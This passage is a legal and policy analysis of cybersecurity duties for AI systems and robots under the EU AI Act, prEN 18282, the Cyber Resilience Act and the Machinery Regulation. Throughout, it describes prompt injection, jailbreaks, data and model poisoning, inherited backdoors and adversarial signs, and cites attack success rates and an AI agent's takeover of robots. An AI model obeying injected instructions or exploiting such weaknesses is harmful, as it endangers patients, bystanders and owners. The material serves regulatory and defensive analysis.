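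Before building a system, a company would carry out a "suitability test". It would ask how much value the AI would add, how easy it would be to attack, how much damage an attack could do, what would be lost without the system, and whether there is an alternative that doesn't use AI. The answers would determine how much to rely on AI, from full autonomy to none. For the hospital delivery robot, the test might lead to a simpler machine that follows a line on the floor and can't read signs.

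Comiter would also require companies to protect their models and training data, watch for people probing a system for weaknesses, and plan their response to an attack. They would have to keep a map of which systems share data or models. If someone found a backdoor in a general-purpose model, the map would show at once which robots might have inherited it.

Much of this resembles the later ETSI standard, which also requires a security assessment before a company decides to build an AI system. The main difference is that Comiter's program would be compulsory for dangerous uses, and a regulator could question a company's judgment that a risk was acceptable. He would not punish companies for every successful attack. They would have to make "reasonable efforts", and those that had carried out the suitability test in good faith could expect more lenient treatment. This is sensible when no complete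 defense exists, but a regulator would have to check that the company had not written the test to justify a decision it had already made.

### Objections to any binding rule

Opponents of legislation can point out that no injury from an attack on an AI system has yet been confirmed, so the benefits are speculative. This is a good reason not to impose expensive duties on every product, but a weaker reason to reject cheap ones. The measure in the invented example would pay for itself even if the yearly chance of a mass attack were 0.4% instead of 1%, and a company would need centuries without such an attack to show that the chance was lower than 0.4%.

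Cost is hardest on small companies, which have to spread it over fewer sales. Sellers in DSIT's survey estimated that 35% of their AI security services are free to the client, while 37% cost £50,000 a year or more. DSIT concludes that cost is unlikely to be a significant barrier for smaller organizations, but that seems optimistic for a start-up that needs one of the expensive services. The best response is to base the duties on how dangerous the product is. A small company with a harmless scheduling app would then have little to do, while one with a heavy robot would still face the cost because its robot can hit someone as hard as a large company's.

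Rules can also produce paperwork instead of better security. A company may hire people to write risk assessments when it needed an engineer to fix the server, and documents are easier to inspect than models. Some documents help, such as records of training data that let a developer trace poisoning. The best remedy is to require things that someone can test. An inspector can try to control a robot from a stranger's account, or press the emergency stop while the main computer is sending other commands. A company can't pass such tests by writing a better report, though passing them doesn't prove that a product is secure.

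These three objections apply to security rules for any product, with or without AI. They are reasons to keep the duties few and proportionate, but not to exempt AI from whatever rules exist.

### Objections to rules written specially for AI

Overlapping rules are mainly a problem for AI-specific law. A surgical robot already falls under medical device law, so a separate AI law could make its maker prove similar things twice. Trail of Bits, a security firm, argues that definitions of AI are so broad that a general licensing scheme would cover far too much software. It says AI rules should generally follow the rules of the sector concerned. Legislators can largely meet this objection by adding AI requirements to existing sector law, as the EU is doing for machinery. They would still need to write some new requirements, because a rule about passwords and updates doesn't require a car maker to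 test for altered road signs.

AI-specific rules can also conflict with openness. Comiter acknowledges that publishing data and models helps outsiders check a system for bias, but also helps attackers. He suggests giving access to a trusted auditor instead. This protects the system better than publication, but the public must then rely on the auditor's competence and independence.

The most serious difficulty is that attacks change faster than legislation. This affects all security law to some extent, especially certificates that cover a fixed version of a product. A rule that a server must check who is sending a command will make sense for decades, but a rule requiring a particular prompt injection filter could be obsolete before it takes effect. The usual solution is to put a general duty in the law and the details in a standard, which experts can revise more quickly. ETSI, for example,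 took eight months to turn its specification into a European standard. The drawback is vagueness, and some companies in DSIT's survey already complained that the codes' language was too general to implement.

Legislators can avoid some of that trade-off by regulating what the machine can do instead of how its model resists attack. Barez recommends zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and a physical emergency brake, neither of which should depend on the AI being right. These rules could stay the same when someone finds a new way to fool the model, provided the attacker can't also tamper with the sensor that detects the person.

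## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets a general duty to resist attacks and leaves the details to a technical standard. The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under their own name. Only high-risk systems have to comply. Software that looks for tumors in scans would usually be high-risk, because medical devices are among the regulated products the Act covers. A general chatbot that a patient asks about cancer symptoms usually would not be, even though its bad advice could be just as dangerous.

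### The duty step by step

The first paragraph of Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's lifecycle, but sets no numerical threshold. Nolte and colleagues interpret "appropriate" using Article 8, which requires providers to take into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The required level therefore depends on what the system is for and rises as defenses improve, so a system that was secure enough at launch may fall short three years later.

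Paragraph 5 deals with attackers. A high-risk system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. The provider's technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with a pre-trained component, such as the general-purpose model from which a robot's model might inherit a backdoor
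- adversarial inputs, which the Act also calls model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which extract training data or the model itself
- "model flaws", which the Act leaves undefined.

Researchers haven't agreed on what "model flaws" means either. Nolte and colleagues suggest it means flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. Prompt injection is not on the Act's list, but the list only gives examples. In any case, a scan with a hidden instruction is an input designed to make the model err.

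It is less obvious who counts as an unauthorized third party. The sender of the calendar invitation that made Gemini open the windows was allowed to send invitations but had no authority over the windows, and so should count. Someone who persuades a chatbot to break its safety rules is a harder case, because that person is an authorized user. Nolte and colleagues think such "jailbreaks" belong under cybersecurity, since they exploit a weakness to misuse the system.

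Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas other EU security laws also require organizational measures, such as rules about which employees may change a model. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 15 implies these as well. Article 26 narrows this gap by requiring the organization using the system, such as a hospital, to take technical and organizational measures to follow the provider's instructions.

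The duty also applies to the whole system, while most research on attacks covers only the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider has to assess each component, including sensors, databases and network connections, and then combine the results. A provider whose model scores well on tests would still have to secure the database connected to it.

### How much risk may remain

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and repeat the process as conditions change. Some risk may remain after these measures, but this residual risk must be acceptable.

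The two articles have to be read together, because Article 15 doesn't state how much resilience is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has added every defense it can to its scan-reading software, and that hidden text still makes the software miss a visible tumor in 4% of attacks. If a radiologist examines every scan independently and overlooks one such tumor in 20, both miss it in 0.2% of attacks. If the hospital uses the software to clear scans that no doctor will see, the tumor goes unnoticed in 4% of attacks.

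The model is the same in both hospitals, but its residual risk is 20 times higher in the second. The provider might reasonably judge only the first use acceptable. It could state in the instructions that the software is only for use alongside a radiologist. This instruction is a legitimate safeguard if hospitals follow it, but a poor one if the provider knows that they buy the software to save radiologists' time.

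### Accidents and attacks under different names

The AI Act uses "robustness" for a system's resistance to accidental causes of failure and "cybersecurity" for its resistance to deliberate ones. Article 15(4) covers robustness against "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups as one solution.

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Cybersecurity Act does not distinguish threats by intent. It defines a cyber threat to include any circumstance, event or action that could harm a system or the people it affects. Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity artificial. They trace it to the Commission's first draft in 2021, because the earlier ethics guidelines behind the law had treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness.

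An assessor and a provider could use "cybersecurity" to mean different sets of failures. This could cause practical trouble because the AI Act accepts a Cybersecurity Act certificate as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the certificate covers it.

The Act also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty is slightly stricter for errors, possibly because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over what attackers do. That reason fits the altered road sign better than the server that never checked a robot vacuum's PIN, because the maker had full control over that check.

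A lawyer could also read the wording the other way, since "as resilient as possible" allows for limits and "resilient" alone does not. That reading is hard to defend because the next sentence of paragraph 5 requires the provider's solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. No court has had to choose between the readings, since the duty doesn't apply yet.

For many AI-specific weaknesses, the difference between an accident and an attack may matter little. A technician's handwritten note in the corner of a photographed tissue sample could mislead a model much as text hidden by an attacker does. A provider that does everything possible about stray writing therefore reduces the risk from attackers but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker can try hundreds of phrases and keep the most damaging one.

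### Measuring resilience

Researchers often measure robustness by how much a model's accuracy drops when its inputs are altered. Nolte and colleagues point out that the result depends on which accuracy measure the tester picks, so a provider could choose one that makes its model look more robust.

Even without any such motive, the size of the drop in performance can be misleading. In the tumor experiment by Clusmann and colleagues, attacks raised the rate of missed tumors by 35 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By this measure Claude 3 Opus is the more robust model, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed fewer tumors both with and without an attack. A regulator interested in safety should look at the error rate under attack as well as the drop.

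Article 15 also requires consistent performance over time but does not specify how much it may vary. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to settle both questions.

### Which weaknesses are specific to AI

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against the exploitation of any system vulnerability, but the attacks it lists are all AI-specific. The Act doesn't define the difference between AI-specific vulnerabilities and others. Nolte and colleagues propose asking whether a vulnerability would disappear if fixed rules replaced the model.

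Hidden text in a scan passes this test. If a program followed the fixed rule "flag any bright area wider than five millimeters", hidden text could not instruct it to ignore one. Suppose instead that the hospital's image server lets anyone on the network swap one patient's scan for another's. The rule-based program would examine the wrong scan just as the AI model would, so this is an ordinary vulnerability. The provider must still address this weakness if it lies in the AI system, but the Act's list of AI attacks offers little help.

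The test shows where a weakness comes from, which usually but not always indicates how to fix it. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard for AI from two European standards organizations, describes an attack in which malicious code inside a model file runs when the system loads the file. Replacing the model with fixed rules would remove the file, so the weakness seems AI-specific, but the remedy is the ordinary precaution of not running code from an unchecked source.

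### Whether a provider can comply

No known defense stops every attack on an AI model, but in developers' own tests, some models have become much harder to attack, at least with prompt injection.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from OpenAI's updated system card of August 2026, which describes the model's tests and risks. Direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time when another OpenAI model generated them. Indirect attacks, which hide the instruction in an email, web page or file that the model reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time. The indirect rates for two related models, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. The indirect figures matter more for bystanders because an outsider can carry out such an attack without an account on the system.

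Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model itself. In Anthropic's tests of a web-browsing agent, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. The models had also improved. Without safeguards, the rate was 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not yet on sale.

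Later models seem to have continued the trend. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next card, notes a further improvement against indirect attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

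These rates are shares of attempts in test environments, so they don't give the probability that someone will break into a real product. They are also a poor basis for ranking models. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that the company already knew about, through one kind of connection. All of these models are general-purpose and work mostly with text and software, so a low rate for a browsing agent is little evidence about a scan reader or a robot's camera.

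A low success rate per attempt may also give less protection than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker may need only one message that works reliably, like the two that got past Dorzhiev's filter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in tests of the model's own behavior doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to tests of attacks.

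### Does the law demand the impossible?

If no defense stops every attack, a law that requires AI systems to be resilient might seem to demand something nobody can build. A provider could spend heavily on security and still break the law the first time an attack succeeded. Providers might then abandon useful products, or conclude that everyone is in breach and stop trying to comply.

The Act's text doesn't support reading it as a demand for full resistance to attack. Article 15(5) requires solutions appropriate to the risks, and Article 9 allows some residual risk. Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act can't require full resistance because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to defenses. The draft standard provides for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" and offers no guarantee against all attacks. A successful attack would therefore not by itself prove a breach.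 An authority would have to examine what the provider knew, which measures were available and how much risk the provider left.

But even under a proportionate standard, a provider's best effort may not be enough. If the residual risk is still unacceptable after every feasible measure, Article 9 does not permit the provider to sell the system for that purpose. The duty has most force here, and a provider can meet it without solving prompt injection, by not offering the system for that use.

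The provider of the boiler's AI assistant, which accepts requests for hot water, can't guarantee that the assistant will ignore a malicious message. But it can have a mechanical valve limit the water temperature whatever the assistant commands. The draft standard explains "control", the last of paragraph 5's verbs, as limiting or containing the consequences of an attack, which arguably covers such a valve. A mechanical limit can't help when the danger is the system's answer itself, as with a missed tumor. The provider then depends on a doctor's independent check, and if the intended use leaves no time for one, it may have to choose a different use.

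The objection is stronger against the law's vagueness. Two competent providers could honestly disagree about whether a residual risk of 0.2% is acceptable, and they would need a standard to settle it because they couldn't do so from Article 15 alone.

### The unfinished standard

prEN 18282 sets out a sequence of steps. The provider describes the circumstances in which the system will operate, identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. For each of the five items in paragraph 5, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. It also has a clause on generative AI and defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act doesn't mention.

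The testing chapter covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, theft of confidential information and combined attacks. It includes a question about how much the attacker is assumed to know, which can greatly affect the result. For example, the misleading road signs in the experiments by Burbano and colleagues came from a program that had access to the operator's standing instructions to the model. A provider that assumed a less informed attacker might report a much better score.

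The draft is narrower than Article 15 because it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A provider could therefore comply fully with the draft and still sell a system that a stranger can take over through a conventional security flaw, such as the missing ownership checks that exposed DJI's vacuums and Unitree's humanoid.

The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk could also mislead a careless reader. It refers to "loss or disruption", and a note explains that threats may "cause harm to an organization". A provider who relied on this wording alone might record a missed tumor mainly as damage to the company's reputation, rather than as harm to the patient. But the draft also repeats the AI Act's broader definition of risk, acknowledges harm to health and safety, and expects providers to feed their findings into the overall risk management process, so a careful provider would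 count the harm to the patient.

If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable while the defenses are so immature, but its value depends on whether anyone with the right expertise reads the justification.

The final text of a standard matters a lot because providers that follow it are presumed to comply once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Some product laws also let a maker that follows harmonized standards avoid assessment by an outside body. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI.

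The standard is well behind schedule. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. DIN (2026), the German standards body, invited comments on prEN 18282 until 15 July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed it that month as under development, along with the standard on AI risk management. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, more than 20 months after the original deadline. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management.

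Adam Leon Smith's *What happened* lists several reasons for the delay, including limited resources, the need for agreement in a very large committee, and requirements that existing international work doesn't cover. More staff could help with the first two. The third is harder to fix because a standard normally records what engineers already know how to do, and they are still learning how to defend against several of these attacks.

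To save time, the standards organizations decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on AI standards that do well enough in the public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. For standards that skip the vote, the organizations hold comments from the consultation for the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the final vote, its first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

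The Commission's guidance is late as well. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It has until 1 August 2027 to explain how makers of regulated products can fit the AI Act's duties into their existing procedures. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply. A medical device company may therefore not know until the summer of 2027 how much of Article 15 it has to follow.

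### Why the duty starts later than planned

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to sensitive uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as university admissions and credit scoring. Few of these uses could physically injure anyone, though the list includes AI safety components in road traffic management and water supply. AI in regulated products was to follow a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Equivalent requirements for machinery are due in its own law by 2 August 2028.

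The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave two main reasons for the delay. The standards, other guidance, national authorities and assessment arrangements needed to apply the rules were late, and keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs more than the legislators thought justified. Without a standard, a provider would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" meant, then perhaps redo the work when the official interpretation appeared.

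Governments were divided over a postponement in September 2025, when Denmark, which was chairing the talks, asked whether the late standards could justify a "pause", as Agence Europe reported in *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. The Commission then proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final law sets fixed dates instead. These give companies and the public more certainty, but if the cybersecurity standard is delayed by another year, the duty will begin for the listed uses without it.

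The delay can easily be criticized because people already rely on these systems. The legislators said they wanted to make compliance easier without reducing protection for health and safety, but for a year or more people will have less protection than the original law would have given them. Other product laws apply in the meantime, but few deal with poisoned training data or hidden instructions.

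The case for waiting is reasonable for AI-specific attacks, where providers don't know what an authority will accept, but weak for ordinary flaws, which engineers already know how to fix and prEN 18282 won't cover. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the AI Act accepts as a way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, should close part of this gap.

Some machines sold after the new dates will also be exempt. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a particular type and model before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Manufacturers need some protection of this kind because they can't redesign an entire product range at once. But defenses against AI attacks often involve retraining the model, and the recital on this grace period doesn't specify whether retraining is a significant change.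 If retraining counts, a company could avoid Article 15 for longer by leaving a vulnerable model as it is.

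## Security rules for connected products, machinery, vehicles and medical devices

Few robot vacuums are likely to count as high-risk AI systems, so Article 15 would do little for a household like Daniel Swenson's even after it starts to apply. If he lived in the EU, the law most likely to help him would be the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for connected products whether or not they contain AI. Vehicles and medical devices have their own security rules instead, while industrial machines must meet both the Act and their own rules.

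The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The maker's own remote data processing counts as part of the product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The Act therefore covers the DJI and Unitree servers that failed to check who owned a robot.

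The Act mostly does not cover chatbots on websites. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's guidance treats an app that the user downloads and installs as a product with digital elements, but not software that the user only accesses remotely. The Act may therefore protect a patient who asks for medical advice through an app, but not one who asks the same model through a browser.

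Robots that rely on another company's model over the internet are a harder case. The legislators say that cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility fall outside the Act. The robot is still covered, so its maker has to consider what the robot might do if someone misleads the model. But it gives the maker no power to inspect the model, and a model company that only offers online access may have no duties under the Act.

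### Duties before and after sale

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must assess a product's cybersecurity risks before selling it and design the product to reduce them, "including in relation to the health and safety of users". The manufacturer should also consider bystanders, such as a patient on crutches near a hospital's delivery robot. This is because the Act uses the definition of cybersecurity in the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which includes protecting other people affected by cyber threats as well as users.

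The product must have an appropriate level of security for its risks. The Act's first annex also lists 13 more specific requirements, which apply where the risk assessment shows that they are relevant. Among other things, a product must:

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale
- come with secure default settings and, where appropriate, automatic security updates that the owner can switch off
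- keep out unauthorized users
- protect commands and programs against changes that the user has not authorized
- keep its essential functions available, even after an incident
- limit the damage that an incident can do
- record relevant internal activity, unless the user opts out.

The first requirement applies to each unit, including new units of an old model. In December 2023, five months before a stranger took over Swenson's vacuum, researchers showed how to get around the PIN on Ecovacs vacuums. Under the Act, Ecovacs would have had to fix that flaw before putting any more affected vacuums on the market.

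Most manufacturers can assess their own products. The Act reserves stricter procedures for listed "important" and "critical" products, such as smart door locks, baby monitors, wearable devices for children, and general-purpose smart home assistants. The list covers a home assistant that can open the windows but not a humanoid robot strong enough to knock someone over. Putting a listed component, such as an operating system or a security camera, inside a robot doesn't change the robot's category. The Commission can add categories, and humanoids seem a good candidate because one of the criteria is how badly someone could harm users' health or safety by manipulating the product.

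After the sale, the manufacturer must keep dealing with vulnerabilities for a "support period". This must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. During that time the manufacturer must test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates, normally for free. It must also tell users which products a flaw affects and how to fix it. Owners of the Unitree G1 lacked this information in August 2026, when nobody had confirmed which software version would fix the Bluetooth flaw.

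The Act handles old machines less well. Before paying, a buyer must be able to see when the support period ends, and updates already issued must stay available for at least ten years. But a robot may keep working long after its manufacturer has stopped looking for flaws in it. If a manufacturer reasonably expects a delivery robot to be used for 8 years and a hospital keeps it for 12, the Act gives the hospital no right to new fixes in the last 4 years.

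The Act also gives security problems some of the consequences that safety defects have long had. A manufacturer who has reason to believe that a product doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it. Authorities can require a recall of even a compliant product if it endangers people's health or safety. They can fine manufacturers who break the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

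### Reporting since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products they sold before its other duties begin. Manufacturers report through a single online platform, which sends each report to the responsible national cybersecurity teams and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the platform was running. All but one of the deadlines in ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem or submits an earlier report.

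| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who takes over his own robot to test it doesn't trigger the duty to report. Sammy Azdoufal, who reached thousands of DJI vacuums by accident, probably wouldn't either, since he had no hostile purpose. The reports should therefore be a better measure of real attacks than a database of flaws is. Attacks that nobody recognizes will still go unreported, and the Act does not require ENISA to publish each report.

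The reporting rules could fit AI-specific weaknesses poorly. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover a robot's tendency to obey misleading signs. If someone used such a sign to attack a delivery robot, the manufacturer would have a good reason to send an early warning. But the deadline for the final report depends on a corrective or mitigating measure, and a complete fix may never exist. A lower speed limit would count as mitigation, so the manufacturer could finish the report without solving the underlying problem.

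The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance is not binding, but authorities and assessment bodies are likely to follow it.

### When compliance also satisfies the AI Act

The maker of a high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements would face two sets of cybersecurity requirements. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act therefore deems the product to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must have the security properties in the Cyber Resilience Act's first annex, its manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as that annex requires, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

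The European Parliament and the Council of the EU repeated this rule in the AI Act in July 2026 to make it easier to find. They did not intend to change how the two laws interact.

A manufacturer who encrypts the robot's data, checks every login and sends out updates has dealt with many ordinary software flaws, but under the last condition still has to show that the AI model is adequately protected. According to Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should cover attempts to alter the system's behavior, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The annex doesn't mention either, so for ways to prevent them manufacturers will probably look to the AI Act's cybersecurity standard, which is still unfinished.

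The rule also does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, so the maker must still address accidental errors, such as misreading a rain-smeared sign, under the AI Act. In practice, one team of engineers could study accidents and attacks together and use the same test results in both sets of documents.

AI systems outside the high-risk class get less explicit protection, because recital 51 doesn't mention them. The general duty to provide security appropriate to the risks and the ban on selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities still apply. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The signs that misled the robot car of Burbano and colleagues arguably show such a vulnerability, and no defense reliably removes it. Read literally, the ban could therefore keep every robot that depends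 on a similar model off the market.

The Act is probably less strict than that, because the ban applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the risk assessment. Under Recital 55, when a requirement doesn't suit a product, the manufacturer can reduce the risk in other ways, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users. The recital's example is a product that has to follow an outdated technical standard to work with other equipment, so applying the recital to AI models would extend it. A reasonable extension would let a hospital robot that reads signs operate in staff corridors at walking pace, with a bumper that doesn't depend on the model. Selling the same robot for use on public streets with only a warning in the manual would be much harder to justify.

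The Act is clearer about retraining than the AI Act's grace period is. A security update that reduces risk without changing the product's intended purpose is not a "substantial modification", so it doesn't require a new assessment. A manufacturer who retrains a model only to make it harder to mislead should normally be able to release the new version quickly. But retraining can change a model's behavior in unexpected ways, and an update that creates a new hazard could count as a substantial modification.

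Makers who build on someone else's model also have to exercise due diligence. The legislators suggest checking whether a component has a CE mark, whether it receives regular updates and whether public databases list any flaws in it. A general-purpose model with a hidden backdoor could pass all these checks. The legislators also suggest additional security tests, which might find the backdoor if the tester happened to try the right trigger.

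### Whether an assessment made at sale can last

Mayoral-Vilches argues in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) that AI agents are about to make the Cyber Resilience Act's assessments almost meaningless. He discusses AI as a tool for finding flaws in other products, not attacks on AI models. His argument is relevant here because the robots those agents attack can hurt people.

He thinks the Act rests on four unstated assumptions:

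1. Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
2. A manufacturer can know which exploitable flaws a product has on the day of sale.
3. Attacks are rare enough to stand out.
4. Manufacturers can fix flaws as fast as others discover them.

He says the Act could still work if the first assumption alone failed, because manufacturers could concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and record their reasons. He thinks the failure of the other three would undermine it. A robot might have no known flaws on Monday, and on Tuesday a new AI agent might find one cheaply. The robot hasn't changed, so nobody has to assess it again, and its declaration of conformity remains valid even though a stranger can now take control of it.

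Mayoral-Vilches cites a public dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. He also cites the final of a US government contest in 2025, where AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted, and 18 real ones, for about $152 per task. He acknowledges that the dataset includes only flaws that attackers exploited, which are under 1% of all recent flaws. He also notes that the zero is partly due to rounding to whole days, and that most of the fall happened before AI agents were any good at this work.

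He wants manufacturers to use AI agents to defend their products continuously, and he wants the law to require a new assessment when attackers' capabilities change significantly. To show that such a defense could work, he reports tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii robotic lawn mower. An AI agent attacked each robot with and without a defensive product called the Robot Immune System.

| Robot | Attack goals achieved, no defense | Attack goals achieved, with defense | Time to detect the attack |
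|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 79% | 14% | Under 8 seconds |
| Hookii mower | 75% | 8% | Under 12 seconds |

Without the defense, the attacking agent gained full control of the humanoid's computer and could operate the robot remotely. On the mower, it overrode the safety functions and the boundary that keeps the machine in its garden. With the defense, it achieved none of this in any run.

These results deserve caution. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the defensive product, and the attacking agent comes from the company's research. The paper doesn't give the number of runs and describes the defender's timings as illustrative. The product also includes a firewall and other conventional protection, so the tests can't show how much the AI defender contributed.

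The choice of comparison is a bigger problem for the argument about the law. Mayoral-Vilches describes the undefended robots as conformant, but it is hard to see how either could meet the Act's requirements. The humanoid's flaw, which researchers had published in September 2025, depended on encryption keys shared across the fleet. The mower had a maintenance service that anyone could use without logging in. New units sold with those flaws in 2028 would have known exploitable vulnerabilities. The tests therefore show that added protection helps a badly secured robot, but not that the same agent would have compromised a robot that met the Act.

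Another reply is that the Act's duties continue after the assessment at sale. The manufacturer must update the risk assessment, test the product regularly and fix new flaws throughout the support period. A manufacturer that learns of a flaw found by an AI agent must start working on it. Manufacturers can use the same agents to search for flaws before attackers do, and the duty to test regularly arguably becomes more demanding as such tools get cheaper.

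Mayoral-Vilches accepts that these duties exist but doubts that fixes can arrive in time. This is a stronger argument. A flaw in a robot's own software, unlike one in a cloud service, stays open until each robot installs an update. If attackers start using a flaw on the day it becomes public, the manufacturer needs five days to write and test a fix, and the average robot installs it ten days later, then the average robot is exposed for 15 days even though the manufacturer has obeyed the law. A defensive agent might block the attack during that time, but Mayoral-Vilches notes that attackers could also target the agent.

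His proposals would be most useful for machines that outlast their support period. After that period, the Act no longer requires anyone to look for new flaws, even though attackers' tools keep improving.

### Machines that must withstand foreseeable attacks

Robots that work in factories, warehouses and hospitals will usually also fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. It mostly deals with familiar dangers such as moving blades and trapped hands. Household appliances such as robot vacuums are generally outside it.

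Two of its requirements concern attacks. Section 1.1.9 of its third annex, on "protection against corruption", says that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not. After an injury, this evidence could help investigators distinguish an intrusion from a fault.

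Section 1.2.1 covers control systems, the parts that turn commands into movement. Where appropriate to the risks, these systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would lead to a hazardous situation. For machinery, this settles the question about hostile outsiders that the ISO/IEC guide leaves open.

A misleading sign on a corridor wall doesn't fit section 1.1.9 well, because nobody has connected a device or changed any software, and the machine's record of interventions would show nothing unusual. Section 1.2.1 fits much better, because it covers malicious acts by outsiders that could make the control system create a hazard. Several experiments with signs have been published, so a manufacturer could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. The manufacturer doesn't have to make the model immune, because the control system as a whole has withstood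 the attack if a separate sensor stops the robot before it touches anyone.

The requirement is limited by the words "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", which leave room for argument. A manufacturer might argue that its product needn't withstand signs taped to walls because it works in a locked warehouse, where visitors can't put them up. That would be reasonable, but the same argument would be weak for a product used in a hospital, which visitors can enter.

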